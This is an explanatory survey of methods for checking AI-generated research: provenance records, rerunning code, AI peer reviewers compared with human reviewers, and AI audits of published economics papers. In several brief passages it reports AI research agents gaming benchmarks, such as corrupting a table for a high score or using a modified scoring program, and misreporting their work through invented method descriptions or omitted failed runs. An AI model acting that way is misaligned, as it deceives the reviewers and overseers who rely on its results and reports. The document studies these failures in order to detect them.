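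Keeping such links is feasible at a much larger scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents recorded which output file each of 1.92 million numbers in their studies came from. Good records mostly reduce the number of claims that nobody can check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared a record-keeping system called Xcientist with three others. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of Xcientist's claims failed to match their sources, code or experiments, or could not be checked against them, and the other systems did worse in every comparison. Most of the difference came from uncheckable claims in the other systems, and much less came from confirmed errors.

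### Does the code run and give the reported score?

Rerunning the code checks a reported score without relying on the agent's log. Meng and colleagues ran each agent's solution on the benchmark's official scoring program and compared the result with the score in the paper. Some scores vary by chance, so they ran the program five times and allowed a difference of 1% or three standard deviations, whichever was larger. If the scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 2, a reported 105 passes and a reported 107 fails. They left out one of the five problems because its score depends on hardware speed.

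Of the 60 remaining papers, 18 failed. The causes varied so much that anyone who finds a failed rerun should ask what caused it before accusing anyone. DeepScientist's one failure was serious, because the paper treated a cost as a score to maximise and so made the worst result look like the best. Several of AutoResearchClaw's failures were more mundane. Some of its programs crashed because helper files were missing, and in one problem the agent had used a modified copy of the scoring program. Other differences were due to chance. Complete files would have prevented the crashes, and a shared scoring program would have exposed the modified copy before anyone wrote a paper.

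A reproducible score can also come from breaking the rules. One problem was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. AI-Researcher's code got a high score by moving values between columns within each row, which destroyed the table. Rerunning the code would give the same score. Meng and colleagues used a language model to look for such tricks, took five votes on each paper, and counted a violation only if a majority agreed. One of DeepScientist's papers used the same trick but passed because only two of the five votes flagged it.

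It also helps to compare the paper's description of the method with the code. AutoResearchClaw did worst here because its paper-writing component gets no information about how the program works, and it made up names and descriptions for algorithms. Even ScientistOne described one simple routing program that used no language model as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by one. A language model made these comparisons too, and people checked only a sample, so the figures in the table's last column are less certain than those for scores and references.

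### How much each check adds

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated paper-reviewing system that combines most of these checks, and its developers tested what happens when one is removed. The system has three layers. It first reads the paper, looks up the references and lists every claim that can be verified separately. It then checks each claim against other publications, the derivations, the code or the design of the experiments, depending on the type of claim. Finally, it runs the code if the code is available and a claim depends on it. A language model makes the judgments that some of these steps require.

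A completed run counts as evidence only if it uses the same dataset, metric and model as the claim. The system may repair a broken file path or install a missing package, but it may not change the experiment, and it records every repair. It then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. A language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, but an ordinary program applies the rules that turn those judgments into a label.

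On 300 papers, 52 of them written by AI systems, FactReview wrongly labelled 6.8% of the faulty or doubtful claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex, a general-purpose coding agent given the same instructions. FactReview also confirmed fewer of the sound claims, 77.6% compared with 81.7% for Codex. Human annotators decided which claims were faulty, starting from a list that FactReview's own software had extracted. They added claims the software had missed, but the comparison may still favour FactReview somewhat.

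Removing the literature check reduced FactReview's ability to find problems the most, lowering recall by 14.6 percentage points. Without the check on experimental design, the share of bad claims that it labelled as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.7%. That share rose to 12.4% when a language model applied the final rules to the same evidence in place of the program, which is a good reason to use ordinary software for simple rules.

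Among the 28 papers with code, running it lowered the share of wrongly supported claims only from 8.0% to 6.5%. The main obstacle was getting the code to work. Even after repairs, only 14 of the 28 papers had an experiment that ran to the end, and only eight gave valid evidence about a claim. Missing data, code or model files affected 11 papers, which is another reason to collect the records first.

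A run that finishes successfully can still reveal a problem with a paper's claims. One paper described a system for generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran it with "university campus" and then "industrial district", keeping everything else fixed. Both runs produced images, but the descriptions that reached the image generator were identical, so changing the instruction had no effect at that stage. FactReview labelled the claim that text controls the scenes as "questioned" and left the authors to explain.

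The checks also saved reviewers time. In a study with ten master's and doctoral students, those who had FactReview's report found an average of 9.4 known problems per paper in about 25 minutes. Those working alone found 5.6 in about 96 minutes. The 25 minutes don't include the time taken to produce the report, which cost $3.20 per paper in model use, or $14.40 in total for papers where an experiment ran to completion.

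### Where these checks stop

Passing these checks does not make the research good. An automated reviewer accepted only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers and gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness, even though almost every number and reference passed. Its most frequent complaints across all the agents were missing comparisons with published methods and tests used in place of measurements of a complete system. One AI reviewer's opinion is weak evidence, but none of the four checks measures the things it complained about. Meng and colleagues also found that vague exaggerations such as "near-optimal" passed the checks, because they contain no number to compare with a log.

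The method can also be wrong even when the log is complete, as with the workshop paper whose training and test data overlapped. The agent that ran the advertising regression could have logged every step without revealing that sales drove the advertising. Rerunning code gives stronger evidence than a model's opinion of the paper, but weaker evidence than a formal proof or a new experiment.

Some errors in code are hard to find even after many readings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI auditors on 81 pieces of scientific code that had failed scientists' numerical tests. Sixteen readings by models from two families missed seven of the faults under one set of conditions and 19 under another. For most of these, both raters judged that the written description did not settle what the code should have done. An auditor can't catch a departure from an unwritten specification,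 so the remedy is a more precise description or a test with a known answer.

The records may be wrong. Luo and colleagues note that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs, and their own editing of logs shows how easily someone with access can change the account of a run. An agent that writes its own log has that access. Even without intending to deceive, an agent summarizing from memory can leave out failed runs or describe the plan instead of what happened.

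The software that runs the agent should write the log and save it where the agent can't change or delete it. The agent also shouldn't control the original data or the official scoring program, and the test answers should stay hidden from it. If nobody took these precautions, a reviewer can still rerun the main experiment from the original data on a separate machine. This will show whether the reported score is real, but it can't recover the failed attempts that the agent left out.

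## Having an AI system criticise the work

A result can pass every check on its records and still come from a poor method or lead to an overstated conclusion. Finding these faults takes critical reading. An AI critic can do a first round within minutes, though the quality depends heavily on how the critic is set up.

### From files to criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe one design in enough detail to follow step by step. They built three AI reviewers, using a different language model for each (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). Each reviewer was an agent that could decide what to open and in what order.

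The reviewer started with a folder containing the manuscript, any figures and supplementary files and, for about three-quarters of the papers, the authors' code. Its instructions listed the six criteria that Nature journals set for peer reviewers, in order of priority: validity, conclusions, originality and significance, data and methods, statistics, and clarity. The reviewer could run programs, edit files, keep a task list and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so that it couldn't find the published version or the human reviews. It returned at most five criticisms, the most significant first.

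Each criticism consisted of a claim, quotations that supported it, and a comment on each quotation. One paper presented a way to speed up simulations of moving molecules, and the AI reviewer claimed that the method could fail unpredictably when its training examples became too similar. It quoted the paper's description of the calculation, the line of code that passed the numbers to a standard solver without checking them, and a warning from the solver's documentation. It also ran that step on a case chosen to be difficult and got an error. An author can check each step of this argument more easily than a general remark about robustness.

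Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a more regimented system, which AAAI used at its 2026 conference. The system received only the PDF of each paper, converted it to text, and gave the model both versions. The model then went through five stages in a fixed order, looking for problems with the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In the evaluation and correctness stages it could run Python code to test calculations, and in the significance stage it could search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and statements that did not match the paper, and revised it. Another AI check looked for problems in the finished review, such as details that revealed who the authors were, and a person inspected what it flagged.

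### Choosing a set-up

The simplest way to get an AI review is to send a model the manuscript with a single request. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 manuscripts from ophthalmology journals, using a two-sentence request and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The reviews were generic. GPT-4o brought up novelty in 75% of its reviews and sample size in 60%, and neither model gave a line number or a reference for any manuscript.

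Single requests work much better with newer models. King and Worthington (2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*) gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, only the manuscript and the guidelines written for human reviewers, and its reviews still outperformed those by paid experts.

An agent takes more effort to set up, but it can open the code and logs. Without them, the AI auditor tested by Luo and colleagues did little better than guessing. The main technical drawback is that an agent may read more than it can hold at once, in which case it summarises the earlier material and can lose details it needs later. Cost is rarely a reason to choose the simpler option, since AAAI's multi-stage system cost less than a dollar per paper.

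The critic can come from the same model family as the system that produced the work, or from a different one. Using the same model is convenient, and self-review catches some faults, as it did for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. But a critic with the same training may have the same misconceptions, so a different family is safer for an outside check. Even a critic from a different family may be less independent than it looks. King and Worthington cite research showing that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models, and Kim and colleagues found that reviewers built on models from three companies often made the same points.

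The instructions can ask for free comments or give the critic a fixed list of things to check. A list makes reviews easier to compare and stops the critic from skipping a dull but necessary check, such as whether the test data were separate from the training data. Free comments can catch faults that nobody thought to list. *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) describes a commercial system called qed that falls between the two. It breaks a paper into a tree of claims, looks for gaps in the support for each one, and suggests either further work or more modest wording. For an AI-generated result, a reasonable approach is to list the six common failures and then ask for anything else that seems wrong.

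Limiting the number of criticisms makes the critic rank them, but a limit of five may be too strict. Kim and colleagues used their experts' ratings to build an automated test called PeerReview Bench. On this test, raising a GPT-5.4 reviewer's limit from five to 15 criticisms increased recall from 27% to 42% without lowering precision.

It is usually better to ask an AI system for criticisms than for a verdict. In the ophthalmology study, each model recommended rejecting 2% of the manuscripts, while human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%. In *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), all 41 AI reviews of cardiology manuscripts recommended major revision or rejection, although the journal later accepted half of the manuscripts. The AAAI system gave no scores or recommendations.

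### Scientists rate the criticisms of 82 papers

Two reviews can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so comparing verdicts with human decisions, as Yamada and colleagues did for their Automated Reviewer, reveals little about the individual criticisms. Kim and colleagues therefore asked 45 scientists to rate criticisms one at a time. The criticisms concerned 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the team had the original manuscript, up to three official human reviews and a review by each of three AI systems.

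The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields. They judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if that rating was above 0, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. A criticism got full marks if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

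| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human on full marks is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 20 percentage points. The smaller leads of the other two models could easily be due to chance. All three AI reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the human's. GPT-5.2 still led on full marks because its correct criticisms were more often important.

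The comparison also favours reviewers who make fewer points. The AI reviewers had to choose their five most significant points, while people could write as many as they liked, including corrections of typing errors that could never earn full marks. The limit probably helped the AI reviewers' percentages, although Kim and colleagues regard it as stricter on them. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by top-rated humans and 259 times to criticisms by GPT-5.2, so an author would have got about twice as many fully useful points from the best human review, along with more minor ones.

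The AI advantage is largest on significance, the measure on which the experts agreed least. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. The experts' overall impressions were also less favourable to the AI systems than the full-marks figures. They thought GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human review in 48.6% of their assessments, and said the same of the other two models' reviews in less than a third.

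### How much a second AI reviewer adds

Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers of the same paper made the same point. They tested an AI judge on 164 pairs of criticisms that people had labelled, used it to compare 65,704 pairs, and corrected the results for its error rate. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for criticisms from two different human reviewers.

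Part of this sevenfold gap arises because the AI reviewers wrote shorter lists, so each match makes up a larger share of the possible pairs. Multiplying each percentage by the average review length (4.2 criticisms for AI, 8.8 for people) roughly corrects for this. An AI criticism then had on average about 0.9 matches in another AI review, and a human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review, so the AI reviewers still overlapped about three times as much. The AI reviewers had all followed the same instructions, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

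One AI review covered 27% of the points in a given human review, about the same as another human review did (26%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the experts judged 82% of these correct. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that people had raised, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that people had commented on. Someone with money for several reviewers would therefore do better to combine an AI reviewer with people than to buy three AI reviews. Agreement among three AI reviewers should not be counted as three independent judgments.

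### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Most of the incorrect AI criticisms came from knowing too little about what is normal in a field, losing track of material in long papers, or overstating minor issues.

The weakness the experts mentioned most often was missing knowledge of the field. In a review of a particle physics paper, GPT-5.2 objected that the authors had released too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. An expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because the physics laboratory CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. It is fair to question this practice, but the objection gives an editor no reason to doubt this particular paper.

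Losing track of material in a paper leads to plainer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The concern was valid in general, but the paper included a correction procedure, with an equation and seven lines of explanation. The quotation format does little to prevent this kind of error, because a quotation can show that something is in a paper but not that something is missing. Anyone reading an AI review should search the manuscript and supplementary files before passing on a complaint that something is missing.

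Slow, technical checking impressed the experts most. They praised the AI reviewers for examining statistical methods in 45 comments and for reading code in 28. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main equation did not match the written algorithm, and used the code to show that the difference mattered. No other reviewer of that paper, human or AI, had checked this. The expert who rated the criticism said that reading the code would take too long to do regularly.

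### One AI review for every paper at a conference

The AAAI pilot tested an AI reviewer during actual peer review. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. Senior committee members could use them when deciding which papers should advance to the second phase, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to them.

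Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising issues the respondent had not considered. They scored worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and offering wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

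Committee members saw the AI reviews more as different from human reviews than as better. Of those who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the number of responses suggests. Participation was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews but less than a third of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate human reviews of their papers more harshly than committee members do, the combined averages will favour the AI system. The AI reviews also gave no score, which may have made authors like them more. A high rating for finding technical errors shows that respondents believed the errors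 were real, but it doesn't show that anyone checked. Biswas and colleagues did test the system separately on papers with planted errors, and it found more of the errors than a model given a simple request.

### AI reviews against well-paid experts

King and Worthington wanted to compare AI reviews with human reviews written under the best possible conditions. They used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a draft from start to finish and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments before the author submits it to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review high or very high quality. The study covered all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews.

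Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two setups. The first used the rapidPeer guidelines and no tools. The second used a specially written prompt and web access, and averaged 12.4 searches per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews. AI judges can be swayed by which text they see first, so GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times.

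*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that when the judge saw only the two reviews, it preferred the AI review every time. The judge might have been rewarding polished writing that had little to do with the manuscript, so King and Worthington also ran a version in which it could read the manuscript. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the judge then preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both presentation orders. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

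A preference for AI writing could still explain some of this. King and Worthington tested for that preference by rewriting the human reviews in the AI system's style and by comparing reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead. They also showed ten randomly chosen pairs to three former editors of leading journals, who did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI system. The editors preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. Ten pairs is a small sample, and three judgments of the same pair are not independent, but the editors' preference can't be due to one AI model favouring another.

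*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections from other researchers. They object that almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, that a language model generated the categories for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The objection about categories seems the weakest, because Dolan describes them as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas and the AI reviews also won overall. The one about specialists is more serious. An experienced editor can recognise a thorough, well-organised review of almost any paper, but only someone from the field can tell when a reviewer's demand is unreasonable. Unreasonable demands were the most common complaint about AI reviews in the study by Kim and colleagues. Erz does not dispute that language models review papers well, and uses them on drafts before showing them to colleagues.

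King and Worthington did not measure whether authors wrote better papers after reading the AI reviews. Turner adds that the results concern advice to authors, not the other purpose of peer review, which is to help editors decide what to publish.

### Mixed results from other journals

By contrast, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok found that the human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's reviews did, according to King and Worthington's summary. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

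Zancanaro and colleagues got a more favourable result when they had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini review 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal. They used the models in "deep research" mode, in which a model searches the web at length before answering. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews, human and AI, in a common format to hide their origin, and two editors scored each review on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The researchers report that the AI reviews did significantly better on five qualities: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness.

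The cardiology study also compared each recommendation with the journal's final decision. The AI reviews matched it for 67.5% of manuscripts and the majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since half of the manuscripts had been accepted, guessing would have been right about half the time. The editor had probably read the human reviews before deciding, which would raise the human reviewers' agreement with the decision. The AI reviewers may also have had an advantage, because all 40 articles have since been published and a web search could have found later versions of some of them.

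The BMJ Group's own comparison has only preliminary results, covering five of a planned 200 submissions. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report that an experienced editor rated 25 reviews by five older models above ten human reviews for identifying strengths and weaknesses, commenting on the writing and figures, and being constructive.

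Lemberger and colleagues asked researchers to compare the qed system's review of their own paper with the human reviews they had already received. The researchers rated the human reviews higher on most qualities, and about the same as the AI review on clarity and politeness. They knew which reviews were human, and they were comparing one AI review with the combined comments of about three people. Two of the study's three authors founded the company behind qed, so they had no obvious reason to bias the results against it. Participants' most popular use for AI review was checking their own manuscripts before submission.

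### Why the comparisons disagree

| Study | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Measure | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshirfar and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, one short request | Ophthalmology journals | Detail, critical analysis and references, scored by two observers | Humans |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | *BMJ Open* | Detail and variety of points | Humans |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed, version 1.0 | About three combined | Authors' ratings | Humans on most qualities |
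| Biswas and colleagues | Multi-stage system, 2025 | AAAI conference | Participants' ratings | AI on six of nine criteria |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as agents | Best and worst for each paper | Specialists' ratings of each criticism | Best human on correctness, GPT-5.2 on full marks |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with web search | Cardiology journal | Scores from two blinded editors | AI on quality, neither on matching decisions |
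| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Well-paid experts | AI judge and former editors | AI |

The age of the models explains much of the difference between these results. The ophthalmology study used models from 2024 and found the human reviews far better. Kim and colleagues used models from late 2025 and found the two close, while the 2026 model did clearly better than the human reviewers. But age can't explain everything, because GPT-4o was also among the models that scored well in the preliminary BMJ study. The scoring differed too. The BMJ editor's scale rewarded constructive comments, which language models have long been good at writing. The ophthalmology scale gave points for line numbers and references to other papers, which the short prompt had not asked for.

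The quality of the human reviews matters less than one might expect. AI reviews did best against rapidPeer's paid experts, where they should have done worst if quality were decisive. The number of human reviewers an AI review is compared with probably matters more. Human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points, so three together raise far more than any one alone, and their combined comments set a much higher bar.

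The judges were also looking for different things. Authors want advice they can act on, editors want a clear and balanced report, and specialists are best placed to say whether a criticism is right. This may explain the sharpest conflict in the evidence, which is over accuracy. Kim and colleagues found AI criticisms less often correct than those of the best human reviewer, whereas King and Worthington found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews. The newer model may make fewer mistakes, but the two measures also differ. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript. An accurate statement that a study had no control group would pass that check, but a specialist could still reject a criticism based on it because studies of that kind never have one.

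For someone validating an AI-generated result, a criticism's accuracy matters more than its helpfulness. None of these studies selected papers for being AI-generated, and most rated reviews more highly if they helped an author improve a manuscript. Such a review could make a paper clearer and more convincing without revealing that its data were invented. Of the AI reviewers compared, those built by Kim and colleagues were the best equipped to notice invented data, because they could open the supplementary files and the code.

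## Using AI to audit published human research

AI critics can also examine papers that people published years ago, and often do so without the authors' consent. These audits show how many errors ordinary human research contains, which is the fair standard for judging AI-generated results. Each fault an AI critic reports is also an AI-generated result, so someone has to check it.

### How an audit works

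An auditor first collects the paper, its appendices, and the authors' data and code. An agent runs the code, compares the output with the published numbers and, if the files allow, rebuilds the analysis from the raw data. A second agent then tries to refute each fault the first reported. Finally, the auditor sends the remaining faults to the authors and publishes their response with the findings. Authors can often explain in a sentence something the files leave unclear, such as why they excluded a group of people.

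Rebuilding an analysis is much harder than rerunning it. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams of researchers tried to reproduce 64 psychology articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The hard part was working out how the original authors had cleaned the data and chosen their sample.

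A failed attempt to reproduce a paper's results can mean that the paper is wrong, that the files are incomplete or that the auditor made a mistake. To separate these causes, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built 221 test tasks for coding agents, using only studies already known to be fully reproducible or to lack the necessary data. Someone auditing an ordinary paper doesn't know in advance whether its results can be reproduced.

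### The audit of Saez and Zucman

*Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, published anonymously in October 2026, is an audit of 138 papers by two economists known for their work on inequality and wealth taxes. One agent running Claude Opus 5.5 and another running GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent tried to refute every problem they reported, discarded those it refuted, looked for problems that both had missed, and graded the problems that remained.

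The audit lists 2,035 problems, about 15 per paper, and classes 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number. The description of its method doesn't mention any human check or any chance for the papers' authors to respond. Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the auditor also released no data or code.

The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen made the audit widely known. Cowen (2026) called it "extensive and thorough" and wrote: "We need a radical revaluation of this work". According to Kelkar, Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", likening him to people who denied the harms of smoking. Zucman added that the code and data behind the research were public and that other researchers had scrutinised it for years. This makes large undiscovered errors less likely, but it does not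 rebut any of the audit's particular findings.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomed the falling cost of checking research but insisted that "replications must also be replicable". He thought the anonymous auditor's failure to meet this condition was reason enough to ignore the audit. That seems right for the totals, because without the agents' calculations and the findings they discarded, nobody can tell how many of the 2,035 problems are real. But it is too strict for individual findings that a reader can check by hand.

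One such finding concerns Tippet and Zucman's 2026 estimate of the revenue from a minimum tax on very rich British households. Each household would pay the difference between 2% of its wealth and the income tax it already pays. According to the audit, the paper assumes that everyone worth over £100 million pays income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth, but the study it cites assumes 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. For a household with £500 million, using the higher figure would cut the new tax from £9 million to £4 million. The auditor estimates that the tax would raise about £8 billion in total, rather than the paper's £10 billion. Anyone can check whether the assumed rates differ by reading the two papers, regardless of who did the audit.

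Other findings are disagreements about assumptions. In one paper, Saez and Zucman count all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. The auditor calculates that under the agencies' assumptions, the top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points since 1950, rather than 13. Counting such disputes together with plain mistakes makes the total hard to interpret.

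The most damaging figure is that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction made the paper's claim look stronger than it was. Honest mistakes should be more evenly split. However, the third agent graded problems by how far they undermined the paper's headline claim. It could therefore have graded errors that made a claim look too weak as minor, which would have excluded them from the count. A fairer test would run the same agents, with the same instructions, on work by economists who reached different conclusions.

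By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent confirmation or refutation of any specific finding. Kelkar wrote in mid-November that nothing had been gained from the dispute. For now the findings are leads to follow up, and none is enough reason to reject a paper.

### Error searches across thousands of papers

It is easier to judge how far to trust such an audit when people check a sample of the reported errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published machine learning papers. The checker first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, then made a second pass to remove false alarms. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

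The researchers then examined all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also found 60% of the 90 errors they had planted in copies of their own papers. In one confirmed case, a paper described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs of items when it contained about 0.3 million. The checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, and people disagreed with that rating for 14 of them.

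If the audit of Saez and Zucman had the same 83.2% precision, about 340 of the 2,035 problems it reported would be false. The real number could be lower, because the audit used newer models, or higher, because a disputed economic assumption is harder to judge than a formula. Bianchi and colleagues did the checking themselves and chose only papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, so their precision figure may not hold for other papers.

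In an even larger search, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an automated workflow to the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles from five leading journals. Their paper, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, reports that the workflow flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. However, a discrepancy can be trivial, and Schwartz and colleagues do not present the workflow as a way of evaluating articles.

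They also tested how much the results depended on small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. But an article may report dozens of estimates, and one close to zero can double after a tiny change. It matters more whether the estimate behind the main conclusion is fragile.

An auditor who tries enough alternative analyses will probably find one in which the original result disappears. *Replication reflections* calls this "negative fishing" and recommends that people who reanalyse a study justify their method in advance. One way is to show that the new method would outperform the original even if all the original authors' assumptions were true.

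AI audits can flag many issues in a paper, but serious errors seem to be much rarer. In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), Cowen quotes an exercise by *The Economist* and Refine, a research-verification company. They used several AI models, with a human check for serious errors, to review 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. They found 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a serious error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on 1,000 AI-written papers and found severe errors in 842. *The Economist* warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable, so the gap is only a rough sign that the AI-written papers were worse.

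### People and AI on the same papers

None of these searches shows whether people would have found the same errors. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, compared people and AI directly in a randomised experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The experiment assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, find coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings.

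Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. Members of AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper, data or code, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
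| Teams that proposed at least one good further test | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found less than half as many major errors, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in minor errors found between the human-only teams and the other teams could be due to chance. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found no evidence that using AI made teams report more false errors, and the AI-led teams' main problem was missing real ones.

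The 37% figure is out of date. The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and people had to upload files to a chatbot, whereas a current agent can open and run them itself. The 2026 workflow built by Schwartz and colleagues made a calculation more than ten times faster, with similar or better accuracy, in 496 articles, which would be hard without first getting the code to work. The result for AI-assisted teams may remain valid for longer if it arose because people read less carefully when they had help, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

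More recent evidence favours combining human judgment with AI. Toda's *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) argues that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that AI can't yet refute economic theory on its own. *The Economist*, in a passage that Cowen quotes, reports Toda's finding that AI makes a suspected flaw easier to check but does not reliably replace the human judgment needed to find it.

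### Good practice as a filter for truth

Once software can check thousands of papers, editors may want it to sort them by signs of good practice. These signs include whether the researchers preregistered the study by recording their analysis plan before seeing the data, whether the result replicates, and whether it survives changes to the analysis. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that none of these should serve as an automatic filter for truth.

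Hullman accepts automated checks for plagiarism, fake citations and results that the authors' code can't reproduce, which show whether a paper is what it appears to be. She objects to ranking or rejecting papers because they lack features that people associate with rigour, such as preregistration. A preregistered study can follow its plan exactly and still measure the wrong thing, and an unplanned discovery can be true.

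Researchers can rerun an analysis with many combinations of reasonable choices, such as which variables to control for. If the result holds in 80% of the versions, that does not mean the claim is 80% likely to be true, because the versions are not a random sample. Someone chose which to include, and experts disagree about which belong. A result can also hold in every version because all of them share a fault, such as leaked test data.

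Hullman adds that any filter changes how researchers behave. If reviewers reward preregistration and robustness, researchers will put more effort into those and less into things software can't easily measure, such as better theory. Giving the flags to a human reviewer doesn't solve this, because they still influence what the reviewer looks at.

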